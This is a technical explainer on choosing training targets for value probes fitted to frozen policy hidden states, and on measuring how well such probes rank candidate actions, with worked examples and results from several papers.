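# Choosing training targets for value probes on policy activations

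## What a value probe is and where its training labels come from

A value probe is a small model that estimates how well a trained network will do from its current position. The network may be a robot controller, a game-playing agent or a language model. The probe's only input is the network's hidden state, a vector of activations the network computes on the way to choosing an action. Its output is one score, such as the estimated chance that the robot will finish its task or that the language model will reach the right answer. *Q-Probe* (Li, Jelassi and colleagues, 2024) defines a probe in general as a classifier or regressor that takes a network's internal activations as input and predicts some feature of interest, which for a value probe is future success.

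Researchers fit value probes partly to learn what a hidden state contains, and partly to get better actions from a network they cannot or do not want to retrain. The second use requires a probe that can rank actions better than the network chooses them. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, found that probes often can. They tested three language models on two tasks, finding a route through a partly hidden 5 × 5 grid and buying products in a simulated web shop, and fitted linear probes to identify the better available actions. In the grid, the probe was right and the model wrong in 34% to 58% of decisions, depending on the model, while the reverse happened in under 2%. In the shop, only the probe was right in about 40% to 44% of decisions, and only the model in 8% to 13%. The shop figures cover only decisions where the model's samples were split between products, not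 all clicks.

A probe learns its scores from labels. Nobody can look up the true label for a hidden state, so researchers use one of several methods to build a label from recorded episodes or from judgments about them.

### Return, value and advantage

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from reward. At each step t, the system is in state sₜ, takes action aₜ and receives a reward.

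- The policy, π(a | s), is the trained network seen as a rule for acting: it gives the probability of each action a in state s.
- The hidden state, h(s), is the vector the network computes at one chosen layer and position when it is in state s.
- A rollout, s₀, a₀, r₁, s₁, a₁, r₂, …, is one continuation of an episode, sampled from the policy until the episode ends.
- The reward, rₜ₊₁, is the number that follows action aₜ; in most of the work below it is 0 until the end, then 1 for success and 0 for failure.
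- The return, Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …, adds up the rewards from step t onward.
- The discount factor, 0 ≤ γ ≤ 1, shrinks a reward once for every step of delay, so that at γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps off counts for about 0.37.
- The state value, V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s], is the average return over all the rollouts the policy might produce from s.
- The action value, Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a], is the average return when action a comes first and the policy takes over afterwards.
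- The advantage, Adv(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better action a is than the policy's average choice in s.

Within a single decision V(s) is the same for every candidate, so ranking by action value and ranking by advantage give the same order.

Language models fit the same scheme. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action, with a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct. V(s) is then the probability that the model will reach a correct answer if it continues from state s.

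Value is always relative to a policy, so a winning chess position has a low value for a player who will blunder it away. Luo and colleagues measure value under two policies, the model's own and an optimal one. In the web shop, they estimate Q under the model's own continuations. In the grid, they score a move by the shortest remaining path on the known map, whether or not the model would follow it.

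Returns also satisfy the recursion Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁. Taking expectations gives the Bellman equation, V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)], where s′ is the next state. Bootstrapped labels are based on this equation.

### From stored activations to a chosen action

Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) carried out the whole procedure in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*. They used Pi0.5, a vision-language-action model (VLA) that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. The procedure has five steps.

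1. Record episodes and store the frozen policy's hidden state at each step. Zhang and colleagues used 1,400 successful and failed episodes from LIBERO-Goal, a simulated benchmark of table-top tasks, which gave 311,719 frames. If a different policy made the recordings, the labels describe that policy's prospects.
2. Attach a label to every hidden state. Theirs was a discounted return: 0.99 raised to the number of steps still to come in a successful episode, and 0 throughout a failed one.
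3. Fit the probe. They used ridge regression, which predicts w·h + b and chooses the weights w to minimise squared error plus a penalty on large weights. It took under five minutes on one graphics processor. Small nonlinear networks are also common.
4. At a decision, sample several candidate actions from the policy and score each. Here there were 16 short action sequences, and a simulator played out the first five actions of each.
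5. Execute the candidate with the highest score, then return to step 4.

In the plate-pushing task, with 300 episodes per method, success rates were 26.7% for the policy's ordinary decoding, 33.7% for a random pick among the 16 candidates, and 44.3% for guided selection. For placing a bottle on a wine rack, the rates were 35.7%, 36.0% and 44.0%, in the same order. There was no clear gain for opening a middle drawer.

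These margins measure more than the probe's effect. The selector kept the candidates that completed the task in their simulated trials and used the probe to choose among them. If none completed it, the selector added the simulator's reward to the probe's score. Random selection used neither the completion check nor the reward, so the 10.7-point gap between random and guided selection on the plate reflects the combined effect of the check, the reward and the probe. The guided runs also took about twice as long as the random ones. Zhang and colleagues call their signal "value-like" because they fitted it to observed outcomes and do not claim that it satisfies the Bellman equation.

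The simplest rule for the last step is to take the top score. Li and colleagues use a softer rule, sampling the final choice with probability proportional to exp(score/β), where a small β comes close to taking the maximum and a large β stays closer to the original policy.

### Scoring a state or scoring an action

The probe in the plate experiment scores states, but the decision is between actions. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried each action first and scored the state it led to. Ren, Salamatian and colleagues (2026), in *V-VLAPS*, write this as Q(s, a) = V(h(s′)), where s′ is the state the simulator reaches after action a. This formula loses little in their setting because the simulator always produces the same s′ from the same action, no reward arrives before the end, and the one step of discounting is the same for all candidates. They fitted a probe to Octo, another robot policy, and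 added the probe's score to a tree search over simulated actions. With 600 seconds of search per episode, the success rate was 87.4% both with and without the probe. With 1,800 seconds, it was 91.6% with the probe and 88.4% without, a small difference for 500 episodes per method.

This way of scoring is harder to interpret in a random environment, because one trial shows only one of the states an action might lead to. Admoni, Ziser and colleagues (2026), in *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents*, measured how much that matters in Craftax, a survival game. They sampled seven continuations of 20 steps each, picked the best and resumed the game from where it ended. One of their scoring rules added the rewards collected along the way to the discounted value of the end state, and several other rules did about as well. In the main setting, return rose by 12.8%. But at 84.9% of these decisions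 all seven continuations began with the same action, so most of the gain came from keeping a lucky run of events. A game allows this if its state can be saved and restored. A physical robot that has found a promising action in simulation must still carry it out for real, where random events may turn out differently.

The other approach is to train the probe on state and action together, so that it outputs Q(s, a) without first trying the action. If the probe is linear, appending a description of the action to the hidden state h(s) is not enough, because h(s) then contributes the same amount to every candidate's score. The ranking depends only on the action descriptions and is the same in every state. Luo and colleagues avoid this in the grid by giving their probe four outputs, one per direction of movement, each with its own weights on the same hidden state. In the shop, they average the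 activations over the tokens that name a product in the prompt, before the model has begun to answer, and train a linear classifier on the difference between two products' vectors. The classifier orders about 80% of pairs correctly. This approach needs no simulator at decision time, but producing the labels took a lot of computation, with 40 sampled continuations for each candidate.

When a language model chooses between pieces of text, the two approaches are the same: scoring a state-action pair also scores the state the action leads to, because writing text only appends it to the prompt. Li and colleagues sample several completions and apply a linear probe to the hidden state of the prompt and each completion together. Trying an action takes the compute needed to generate it.

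### Two candidates and four kinds of label

Suppose a robot policy is choosing between two candidate actions, A and B. If the robot takes A and then follows the policy, it succeeds 60% of the time. If it takes B first instead, it succeeds 50% of the time. With a reward of 1 for success and no discounting, Q(s, A) = 0.60 and Q(s, B) = 0.50, so the action gap is 0.10. If the policy picks each action half the time, V(s) = 0.55 and the advantages are +0.05 for A and −0.05 for B. A probe with the correct values for both actions picks A.

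The experimenter sees only episodes, never the numbers 0.60 and 0.50. Suppose one rollout after A succeeds and one after B fails, and each passes through three states. The table labels all six states in each of the four ways. It uses γ = 0.9 because without discounting, the return here would equal the outcome. The bootstrapped labels also depend on the half-trained probe's current estimates. Assume these are 0.50 and 0.70 for the second and third states after A, and 0.40 and 0.20 for those after B.

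| State | Monte Carlo return | Bootstrapped target | Outcome label | Preference comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After A, 3 decisions left | 0.81 | 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.45 | 1 | better than B's state |
| After A, 2 left | 0.90 | 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.63 | 1 | better than B's state |
| After A, 1 left | 1 | 1 | 1 | better than B's state |
| After B, 3 decisions left | 0 | 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.36 | 0 | worse than A's state |
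| After B, 2 left | 0 | 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.18 | 0 | worse than A's state |
| After B, 1 left | 0 | 0 | 0 | worse than A's state |

A Monte Carlo target is the actual return that followed the state. Zhang and colleagues and Ren and colleagues use this target. A bootstrapped, or temporal-difference, target is the next reward plus the probe's own discounted estimate for the next state. Xu and colleagues train their value probe on this target. An outcome label assigns the final result to every state. For example, Li and colleagues label a program 1 if it passes all its tests and 0 otherwise. A preference comparison records only which of two things is better. Li and colleagues fit these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability that the first is better.

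All these labels can be wrong about A and B, for different reasons.

Variance is the scatter that comes from a finite sample. A single rollout after A gives 1 or 0, even though A's success rate is 0.60. With one rollout per candidate, there is a one-in-five chance (0.5 × 0.4) that B succeeds and A fails. Averaging over more rollouts reduces the scatter slowly. At 40 rollouts per candidate, the number Luo and colleagues used, each average still has a standard error of about 0.08, nearly as large as the 0.10 gap between A and B.

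Bias is the error that would remain with unlimited data. If the rollouts after A came from a clumsier policy that succeeds only 45% of the time from there, averaging a million of them would still give about 0.45. A linear probe can also add bias if no weighted sum of the activations tracks the difference between A and B, and more episodes won't fix this. An error affects the choice between A and B only if it stops A from scoring higher, so adding 0.10 to both scores does no harm.

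Label noise is an error in the record, such as when the robot succeeds after A but the automatic checker marks a failure. In an unlucky rollout, the robot really did fail, so the label is correct. Label noise does not always average out. If the checker flips one result in ten at random, the long-run average after A is 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.58, while B stays at 0.50. This shrinks the gap between A and B by a fifth, however many rollouts are averaged.

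### Frozen probes and fully trained models

Much of what researchers know about these labels comes from models other than probes. Training a probe on a frozen network changes only the probe's weights, so the hidden states stay the same. Training a full value or reward model also changes the underlying network, so the labels affect what the hidden states contain.

A value head is an output added to a network, usually an agent's, to predict value. When it is trained jointly with the agent, both adapt to the label. The value head that Admoni and colleagues use came with their trained agents, so it is not a probe in this sense, even though no weights change while the agent plays. Ren and colleagues also call their model a value head, but it is a probe because they trained it with Octo's weights fixed.

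Reward models are the language-model counterpart. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe: train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences, train a reward model on them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's ratings. A reward model rates a finished response, whereas a value model predicts how a partial response will turn out if a given policy completes it. When the candidates are finished responses, nothing remains to be predicted, so each candidate's reward equals its action value.

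A probe is much smaller than a value model the size of the policy. The linear probe of Li and colleagues has 4,096 dimensions and trains in seconds, while even a light form of finetuning on the same model takes several hours. A smaller model is not necessarily a worse predictor. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared a light probe with a separately trained value model as large as the policy, on four language models of 1.5 to 120 billion parameters. They concluded that the probe can predict expected reward directly from the policy's hidden states.

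Findings from training a full network carry over to probes only in part. The variance of Monte Carlo returns comes from the policy and its environment, so findings about it still apply to probes. Results that depend on the network changing its features to fit the labels do not carry over, because a probe is trained on fixed features.

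## What a probe must get right to rank candidate actions

In the robot example, where A is worth 0.60 and B 0.50, the choice depends only on which action scores higher. Scores of 0.95 for A and 0.90 for B are far too high but still lead to the right action, while errors of only 0.06 lead to the wrong one if they put A at 0.54 and B at 0.56.

### Three kinds of error

A shared shift adds the same amount to every score at one decision, so that score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c(s). The term c(s) cancels in every difference between candidates, however large it is and however much it changes from state to state. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, make this point for reward models: adding any function of the prompt alone leaves every comparison between responses to that prompt unchanged. It also leaves best-of-n selection unchanged, in which a system samples n responses and keeps the top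 scorer. (Pairwise training puts no constraint on c(s), for the same reason.)

The shift does matter when a selector compares scores from different decisions. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used six reward models to pick the top 30% of a pool of responses to many prompts. They then subtracted from each score the average score of other responses to the same prompt. The order within each prompt stayed the same, but the average helpfulness of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. A tree search that compares states reached through different earlier actions and a rule that stops a robot when its score drops below a threshold have the same weakness.

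An increasing transformation replaces every score with f(score), where f is strictly increasing and the same for all candidates at the decision. If the probe outputs the square of the true value, A gets 0.36 and B gets 0.25, so A still wins. The function can't have flat stretches, because they create ties. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied a language model that rated responses from 0 to 100. The model used only about 20 distinct values, and 67% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt tied.

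The order can also change if f is applied before averaging. Suppose f squares each value, A always leads to a state worth 0.50, and B leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or one worth 0.90. The true values of A and B are 0.50 and 0.45, but their average squares are 0.25 and 0.405, so B now ranks first. A transformation can also change the selection probabilities under the softer exp(score/β) rule of Li and colleagues. Adding the same constant to every score has no effect on them, but doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

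An error that differs between candidates can reverse their order. B overtakes A when B's error exceeds A's by more than the action gap of 0.10. If no error is larger than Λ in either direction, two errors can close a gap of at most 2Λ, so the probe always ranks two candidates correctly when the gap between them is wider than that. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) uses this bound to limit how often errors in the scores can change the chosen action.

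### Variance between and within decisions

A set of recordings covers many decisions. In some states almost any action leads to success, and in others almost none does. Let m(s) be the average value of the candidates at decision s. The variance of the true values, taken over all decisions and candidates, then has two parts:

Var(Q) = Var(m(s)) + E[Var(Q | s)]

Var(m(s)) is the variance between decisions, and E[Var(Q | s)] is the average variance within them. Suppose they are 0.04 and 0.0025. A and B have a variance of 0.0025 because each lies 0.05 from their average of 0.55.

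A probe that predicts m(s) perfectly and gives that score to every candidate has an R² (the share of variance it explains) of 0.04/0.0425, or about 0.94. But its candidates all tie, so it picks between them at chance. A probe that instead outputs each candidate's exact difference from m(s), plus one constant for the overall average, ranks the candidates in every decision perfectly but has an R² of about 0.06.

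The difference is harder to see when the test labels are outcomes, because outcomes add noise. With an overall success rate of 50%, a 0-or-1 outcome has a variance of 0.25. A probe that outputs every true value exactly would have an R² of 0.17, and the probe that ties all its candidates would have an R² of 0.16.

Training on squared error has the same imbalance. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the loss on a group of responses into the squared difference between the average score and the average rating, plus the variance of the individual errors. In the example, a probe that starts from a constant prediction can cut its loss by 0.04 by learning m(s), but only by a further 0.0025 by learning to rank. A penalty on large weights can therefore suppress the ranking part while leaving most of the fit intact.

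Dropping the term for the average does not reliably improve ranking. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried it when finetuning whole reward models, including one with 1.7 billion parameters. On groups of four rated responses per prompt, it raised that model's accuracy on pairs within a prompt from 0.753 to 0.761. On a different set of ratings, where they trained on pairs, it lowered accuracy from 0.681 to 0.650.

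The between-decision share varies widely across datasets. Landesberg found that differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in reference quality labels for responses to 5,000 chatbot prompts. The language-model judge had a correlation of 0.47 with those labels over all responses, but only 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average. In the human ratings that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used, the between-prompt share was 26% in one collection and about zero in another.

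### Why pooled AUROC can mislead

For outcome labels, the usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores above a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits it by whether the success and the failure come from the same problem:

AUROC(pooled) = λ · AUROC(within) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(between)

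Here λ is the share of success–failure pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. A score that depends only on the problem has a within-problem AUROC of 0.5, because it ties on all of these pairs. With one attempt per problem, λ is 0 and the pooled AUROC contains no within-problem comparisons. More attempts per problem help little. If the number of successes and the number of failures are the same across 100 problems, λ is 0.01, and improving the within-problem AUROC from chance to perfect adds 0.005 to the pooled AUROC.

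Bulut tested a probe on 128 maths problems with 256 solutions each, all from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The probe used hidden states four tokens into each solution, and its pooled AUROC was 0.849. On the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare, its within-problem AUROC was 0.496, which is about chance. It was also at chance at nine later positions, up to 512 tokens. A score based only on the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem had a pooled AUROC of 0.981.

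The training may have been the cause, since training a probe on all problems together does little to reward learning differences within them. Bulut therefore subtracted each problem's average hidden state and retrained the probe. The within-problem AUROC was 0.490 at four tokens and 0.556 at 32. Most of this weak signal came from three problems on which the model rarely failed.

### Predicting correctness before the answer

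Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found a stronger signal between answers to the same question. The study used Ouro-RLTT, a looped language model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs the same 48 layers four times on each token. The model answered each logic puzzle four times, with the options True, False and Unknown.

The probe was a logistic regression on frozen hidden states from three layers across all four loops, averaged over the prompt and the first 48 generated tokens. It was trained to predict whether each answer would turn out to be correct. A text filter removed answers that stated a conclusion within those 48 tokens, so that the probe had to predict the result instead of reading it from the text.

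On held-out answers from a set of 599 questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence, the probability the model gave to the tokens it had sampled. But token confidence is a weak baseline if some questions are much harder than others. Using only the number of proof steps a question needs and the length of the prompt gave an AUROC of 0.686.

Kirin then specified a new analysis in advance and ran it on 1,164 harder questions. The baseline combined token confidence with six features of the question, including proof depth, prompt length and which option was correct. It had an AUROC of 0.681, compared with 0.683 for the hidden states. Combining the two raised the AUROC to 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline (95% interval −0.006 to 0.109). It is therefore unclear whether the hidden states added anything to the baseline across questions.

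Comparing a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question removes the effect of question difficulty, and matched-pair tests on robot policies have the same purpose. In the 73 answer pairs in the held-out data, the probe scored the correct answer higher 74% of the time (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. Kirin's later check on all 237 pairs, using probes not trained on the question being tested, gave 71%.

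This is evidence that a probe trained on plain outcome labels can learn more than difficulty, though what it learned may be narrow. In 185 of the 237 pairs, the incorrect answer reached its conclusion first. The probe was right in 76% of those pairs and 52% of the rest, so it may mostly detect wrong answers that reach their conclusion early. A simple classifier using word and character counts from the text of the same 48 tokens did as well, getting 75% of the 73 pairs right.

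The result has not carried over to other settings so far. The probe was right in 53% of pairs on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and in 57% on another version of the model. Both intervals include chance.

Kirin also used a probe to select among four finished answers, which is closer to ranking candidate actions. On 32 held-out questions with both correct and incorrect answers, the probe picked a correct one 27 times, compared with an average of 20.7 for random choice. A selector that used only surface features of the text picked a correct one 24 times, and the sample is too small to distinguish that result from the probe's.

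### POISE: a target that leaves out the candidate

Some probes are deliberately trained to predict a value that does not depend on the individual candidate. POISE, the training method in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, uses a probe to predict a prompt's expected reward. It samples a response, subtracts this prediction (called a baseline) from the response's reward, and uses the difference to update the language model. A good baseline makes the updates less noisy without changing their average, as long as it does not depend on the response whose reward it is subtracted from.

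If there are K rollouts for prompt x, the probe's target for rollout i is the average reward of the others:

V̂₋ᵢ(x) = (sum of rⱼ over all j ≠ i) / (K − 1)

The probe's inputs come from rollout i and consist of hidden states from the end of the prompt and the end of the reasoning, plus measures of how uncertain the model was about its tokens. To keep the baseline independent, POISE samples two responses and predicts each one's baseline from the other's inputs.

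The target works well for this purpose. With the model Qwen3-4B, POISE averaged 58.1 points over 17 benchmarks, compared with 56.8 for DAPO, which samples eight responses per prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. The independence rule also matters. In a separate maths test, POISE scored 50.1, while a version that sampled one response and predicted the baseline from that same response scored 40.7.

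This probe's target gives it no basis for choosing between two responses to the same prompt. Once the prompt is fixed, the rewards of the other rollouts are independent of rollout i, so the ideal prediction is V(x) for every response.

In a finite sample with both successes and failures, the failed rollouts get higher labels than the successful ones, because each rollout's label is the average reward of the others. If four of eight rollouts succeed, each success is labelled 3/7 and each failure 4/7. With one success and one failure, the success is labelled 0 and the failure 1. Over many samples, pairs that both succeed or both fail balance this out, but a probe flexible enough to memorise each training prompt's average could still learn the reversed order.

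In practice the probe might rank responses slightly better than chance, because a response that has gone wrong may have hidden states like those produced on hard prompts and so get a lower score. The published accuracy figures don't show whether it does, because they compare the predictions with the average reward of eight rollouts, which is the same for all responses to a prompt. The paper describes the probe as predicting the prompt's value, not as checking the model's reasoning.

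### Action gaps and selection error

The average value lost to candidate-specific errors depends on the action gap. Suppose the errors on two candidates are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If the gap is Δ, the selector picks the worse candidate with probability Φ(−Δ/(σ√2)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The average value lost is Δ times that probability. The table uses σ = 0.08, about the standard error of an average over 40 rollouts.

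| Action gap | Chance of picking the worse candidate | Average value lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 46% | 0.005 |
| 0.05 | 33% | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 19% | 0.019 |
| 0.30 | 0.4% | 0.001 |

Ranking mistakes lose the most value on average when the gap between two actions' values is about the size of the probe's error. Much smaller gaps lead to many mistakes, but each loses little value, and much larger gaps lead to almost no mistakes. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) reaches the same conclusion about agents that act on noisy value estimates. It adds that bias can spread between states during training and make even a clearly bad action look best.

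Picking the candidate with the highest score also makes that score a poor forecast of the candidate's value. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this problem for decision analysts who rank projects by estimated value and then trust the top project's estimate. Suppose a policy proposes 16 candidates, as in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, and all 16 are worth 0.50. Their scores differ only by error, so the candidate with the largest positive error gets the highest score.

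*Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the expected largest of K independent standard normal errors as K ∫ x Φ(x)ᴷ⁻¹ φ(x) dx, where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is its cumulative distribution function. This is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.03 for four and about 1.77 for 16. If the errors have standard deviation σ = 0.08 and 16 candidates all have a true value of 0.50, the highest score averages 0.64, which is 0.14 too high.

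No value is lost here, because every candidate is equally good. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on randomised experiments, also separates choosing an option from estimating its value. Regret, the value lost by a choice, depends only on true outcomes, so it is zero whenever the chosen option is the best one, no matter how wrong its estimate is.

When the candidates do differ in true value, choosing the top scorer produces both a real gain and an overestimate. Suppose true values and errors are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.08. Among 16 candidates, the top scorer's score is on average 0.167 above the mean, but its true value is only 0.047 above the mean. A perfect ranking would gain 0.088, so the probe captures 53% of the possible gain. Under these assumptions, that fraction always equals the correlation between score and true value within a decision. Landesberg's judge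 came close to this equality, with a within-prompt correlation of 0.27 and 21% of the possible gain.

The overestimate gets smaller as the true values move further apart, and this result still held after Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected errors in their original simulation. It is also smaller when candidates share part of their error, because the shared part shifts all their estimates equally.

Unequal errors make things worse, because a candidate with a very uncertain score is more likely to rank first. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which a model is accurate on average but wrong where data are sparse. The optimiser picks an option from that region, with a predicted outcome about as good as the best achievable one but an actual outcome of zero. A value probe is at similar risk when a policy proposes an action unlike anything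 in the recordings.

### Measures of ranking

Pairwise accuracy within a decision is the share of candidate pairs with different true values that the probe orders correctly, where both candidates come from the same decision. A tie in the probe's scores counts as half correct, so chance is 0.5. If the labels are 0 or 1, this is the within-decision AUROC, such as Kirin's 74%.

Rank correlation compares the full order of the candidates. Kendall's τ is the share of correctly ordered pairs minus the share of wrongly ordered ones, so without ties it equals 2 × pairwise accuracy − 1. It runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect one.

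The value lost by choosing the highest-scoring candidate, â, is maxₐ Q(s, a) − Q(s, â), averaged over decisions. Landesberg also reports recovery, the gain over a random pick divided by the gain from perfect selection.

These measures can disagree. In an example from Landesberg, four candidates are worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. One probe ranks the 0.90 candidate first but reverses the other three. Another orders those three correctly but ranks the 0.90 candidate last. Both get three of the six pairs right, so both have a pairwise accuracy of 0.5 and a τ of 0. But the value lost is 0 for the first probe and 0.20 for the second. Value lost is therefore the measure that matters for choosing actions, while pairwise accuracy helps to explain it and needs less data.

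Value lost is also the hardest of these to estimate, because the true values have to come from rollouts. If an experimenter runs 40 rollouts for each of 16 equally good candidates and treats the highest average as the best available value, that average will be about 0.14 too high. Every probe will then seem to lose about 0.14 per decision, even though it has lost nothing. The experimenter can avoid this error by using one batch of rollouts to identify the best candidate and a fresh batch to measure its value.

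## Training on Monte Carlo returns

The most direct way to label a hidden state is to wait until the episode ends and compute the return from that state onward. One backward pass from the last step computes the return for every state, using Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁. The experimenter then chooses the probe f that minimises the average of (f(h(sₜ)) − Gₜ)² over all the stored states.

With a single reward of 1 for success at the end, step t of a successful episode with T steps gets γ^(T−1−t), and every step of a failed one gets 0. (At γ = 1 these returns are plain outcome labels.)

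VAPO, a method for training language models to reason at length, also uses Monte Carlo returns as value targets, although its formula for them includes the value model's own estimates. A parameter λ sets how much those estimates count. Shao and Cheng (2025), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO*, show that the estimates cancel at λ = 1, the setting VAPO uses.

### What the fitted probe predicts

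For a single hidden state h, the expected squared error has two parts:

E[(f(h) − G)² | h] = (f(h) − E[G | h])² + Var(G | h)

The probe can't change the second part. The first part is smallest when f(h) = E[G | h], the average return over all the times the policy was in hidden state h. Individual labels can therefore be far from the true value, as 0 and 1 both are for a state worth 0.60, as long as they are right on average. A linear probe gets as close to this average as a weighted sum of activations can. If A and B lead to the same hidden state, the probe gives them the same score no matter how many labels it is trained on.

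Averaging returns estimates a policy's value only if that policy generated the rollouts. *ProAct* (2026), a paper on language-model agents that play games, used random moves in its rollouts because its 4-billion-parameter model took three to six seconds to produce one step. With random moves, it ran more than 1,000 rollouts of the puzzle game 2048 in under three seconds. Their average has little variance, but it measures how well random play would do. A position that survives careless moves can therefore score higher than one that rewards careful play, even if the model would do better from the second.

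A selector also changes the policy, because it will choose among candidates at later steps. If the original policy's values are exact, picking the candidate with the highest Q at every decision still does at least as well on average as the original policy, a standard result called policy improvement. But those values can be too low for an action that leads to high returns only if good choices follow, since the selector might make those choices when the original policy would not.

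The episodes must also be complete. Suppose that half of A's successes come after the recording stops, while all failures and all of B's successes come before. If the experimenter counts unfinished episodes as failures, A's labels average 0.30, below B's 0.50. If the experimenter discards them instead, A's labels average 0.30/(0.30 + 0.40), or about 0.43. Both methods wrongly rank B above A, and collecting more data this way makes that error more likely.

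A time limit causes no such bias if it is part of the task. A robot that must finish within 300 steps has failed if it hasn't finished by step 301, so 0 is the correct label. The value then depends on how much time is left, so a probe can predict it well only if the hidden state contains some information about the time.

### One rollout or several

A recorded episode gives one label per state. For a more precise label, the experimenter can go back to a state, sample K continuations and average their returns. This requires a simulator that can restore a saved state. With a language model, it only requires continuing from the same text.

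Suppose each return G is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Then G² = G, so the variance of one return is E[G²] − E[G]² = p − p² = p(1 − p). The sum of K independent returns has variance Kp(1 − p). Dividing the sum by K divides its variance by K², so the average has variance p(1 − p)/K.

With one rollout after each candidate in the robot example, A succeeds and B fails 30% of the time (0.6 × 0.5), which gives the right order. The reverse happens 20% of the time, and the other 50% are ties. For larger K, the difference between the two averages is roughly normal, with mean 0.10 and variance (0.24 + 0.25)/K. The chance of the right order is then

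Φ(0.10 × √K / 0.70)

With 8 rollouts per candidate, the chance of correctly ranking two candidates whose values differ by 0.1 is about 66%. Reaching 95% takes about 133 rollouts per candidate, or 266 in total. The number of rollouts needed grows with the inverse square of the gap in value, so a gap of 0.05 needs about four times as many.

Larger gaps in value take far fewer continuations to detect. *ForkGRPO* (2026) measured this on GSM8K with diffusion language models, which fill in text over several passes. It estimated the value of successive states in a solution and checked how often small samples agreed with a reference of 32 continuations on whether the value rose or fell. Agreement was 74.4% with two continuations, 84.1% with four, 92.3% with eight and 94.8% with 16. These figures somewhat overstate the accuracy of small samples, because the samples were drawn from the same 32 continuations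 and so shared part of the reference's error.

The formula p(1 − p)/K also assumes independent rollouts. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) notes that this assumption can fail if rollouts share random events, the policy adapts to earlier rollouts, or a systematic bias makes them follow similar paths. If every pair of rollouts has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is p(1 − p) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/K], which never falls below ρp(1 − p). At p = 0.5 and ρ = 0.05, the standard deviation stays above 0.11 however many rollouts there are, which is more than the gap between A and B.

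Sharing randomness between the two candidates can help. When the rollouts after A and after B face the same random events, luck that affects both equally cancels in the difference between their returns.

Mixing two ways of sampling can bias the labels. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) used sets of K rollouts, with one greedy rollout, in which the model always took its most likely token, and K − 1 random samples. The greedy rollout ends the same way every time, so it adds no scatter. Near p = 0.1, the success rate has a standard deviation of 0.099 at K = 8 and 0.073 at K = 16, slightly less than the 0.106 and 0.075 of fully random sets. But the greedy result makes up 1/K of every label, however likely that result is under random sampling. Suppose random samples succeed with probability 0.6 after A and 0.5 after B, but the greedy rollout fails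 after A and succeeds after B. With K = 8, the expected labels are 0.525 for A and 0.5625 for B, which wrongly ranks B above A.

### Why a probe needs fewer rollouts per state

The figure of 133 applies when the only information about A and B is their own rollouts, but a probe also learns from other states. Suppose the recordings contain 133 similar decisions, each with one rollout after an action like A and one after an action like B. If a shared feature of the hidden states separates the two kinds of action, the probe can learn the average difference about as precisely as it could from 133 rollouts after each action at a single decision.

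Linear regression makes the saving explicit. For a probe with d weights, fitted without a penalty to N states with K independent rollouts each, the average variance of its predictions on those states is about

p(1 − p) × d / (N × K)

if p is similar throughout. Only the total number of rollouts, N × K, matters. One rollout from each of 10,000 states gives the same precision as ten from each of 1,000, and it covers more kinds of state. The price of pooling is bias, since the probe will misjudge a decision in which the shared feature doesn't have its usual effect.

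POISE relies on this kind of pooling. With two responses per prompt, each label is the other response's reward, a single 0 or 1. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* reports that the probe's accuracy nevertheless stayed steady throughout training. The paper also compared one rollout per prompt with eight rollouts per prompt on an eighth as many prompts, which kept the total number of rollouts the same. The eight-rollout version gave noisier updates to the language model. That experiment measured policy updates, not the probe's fit, but similar reasoning applies to the probe because repeated rollouts from one prompt provide no information about other prompts.

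Averaging returns from the same state is still worthwhile when there are few distinct states or the experimenter can easily restart from them. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) cuts a language model's reasoning at set points, samples K completions from each, and trains a small two-layer probe to predict their average accuracy, because a single completion can be noisy.

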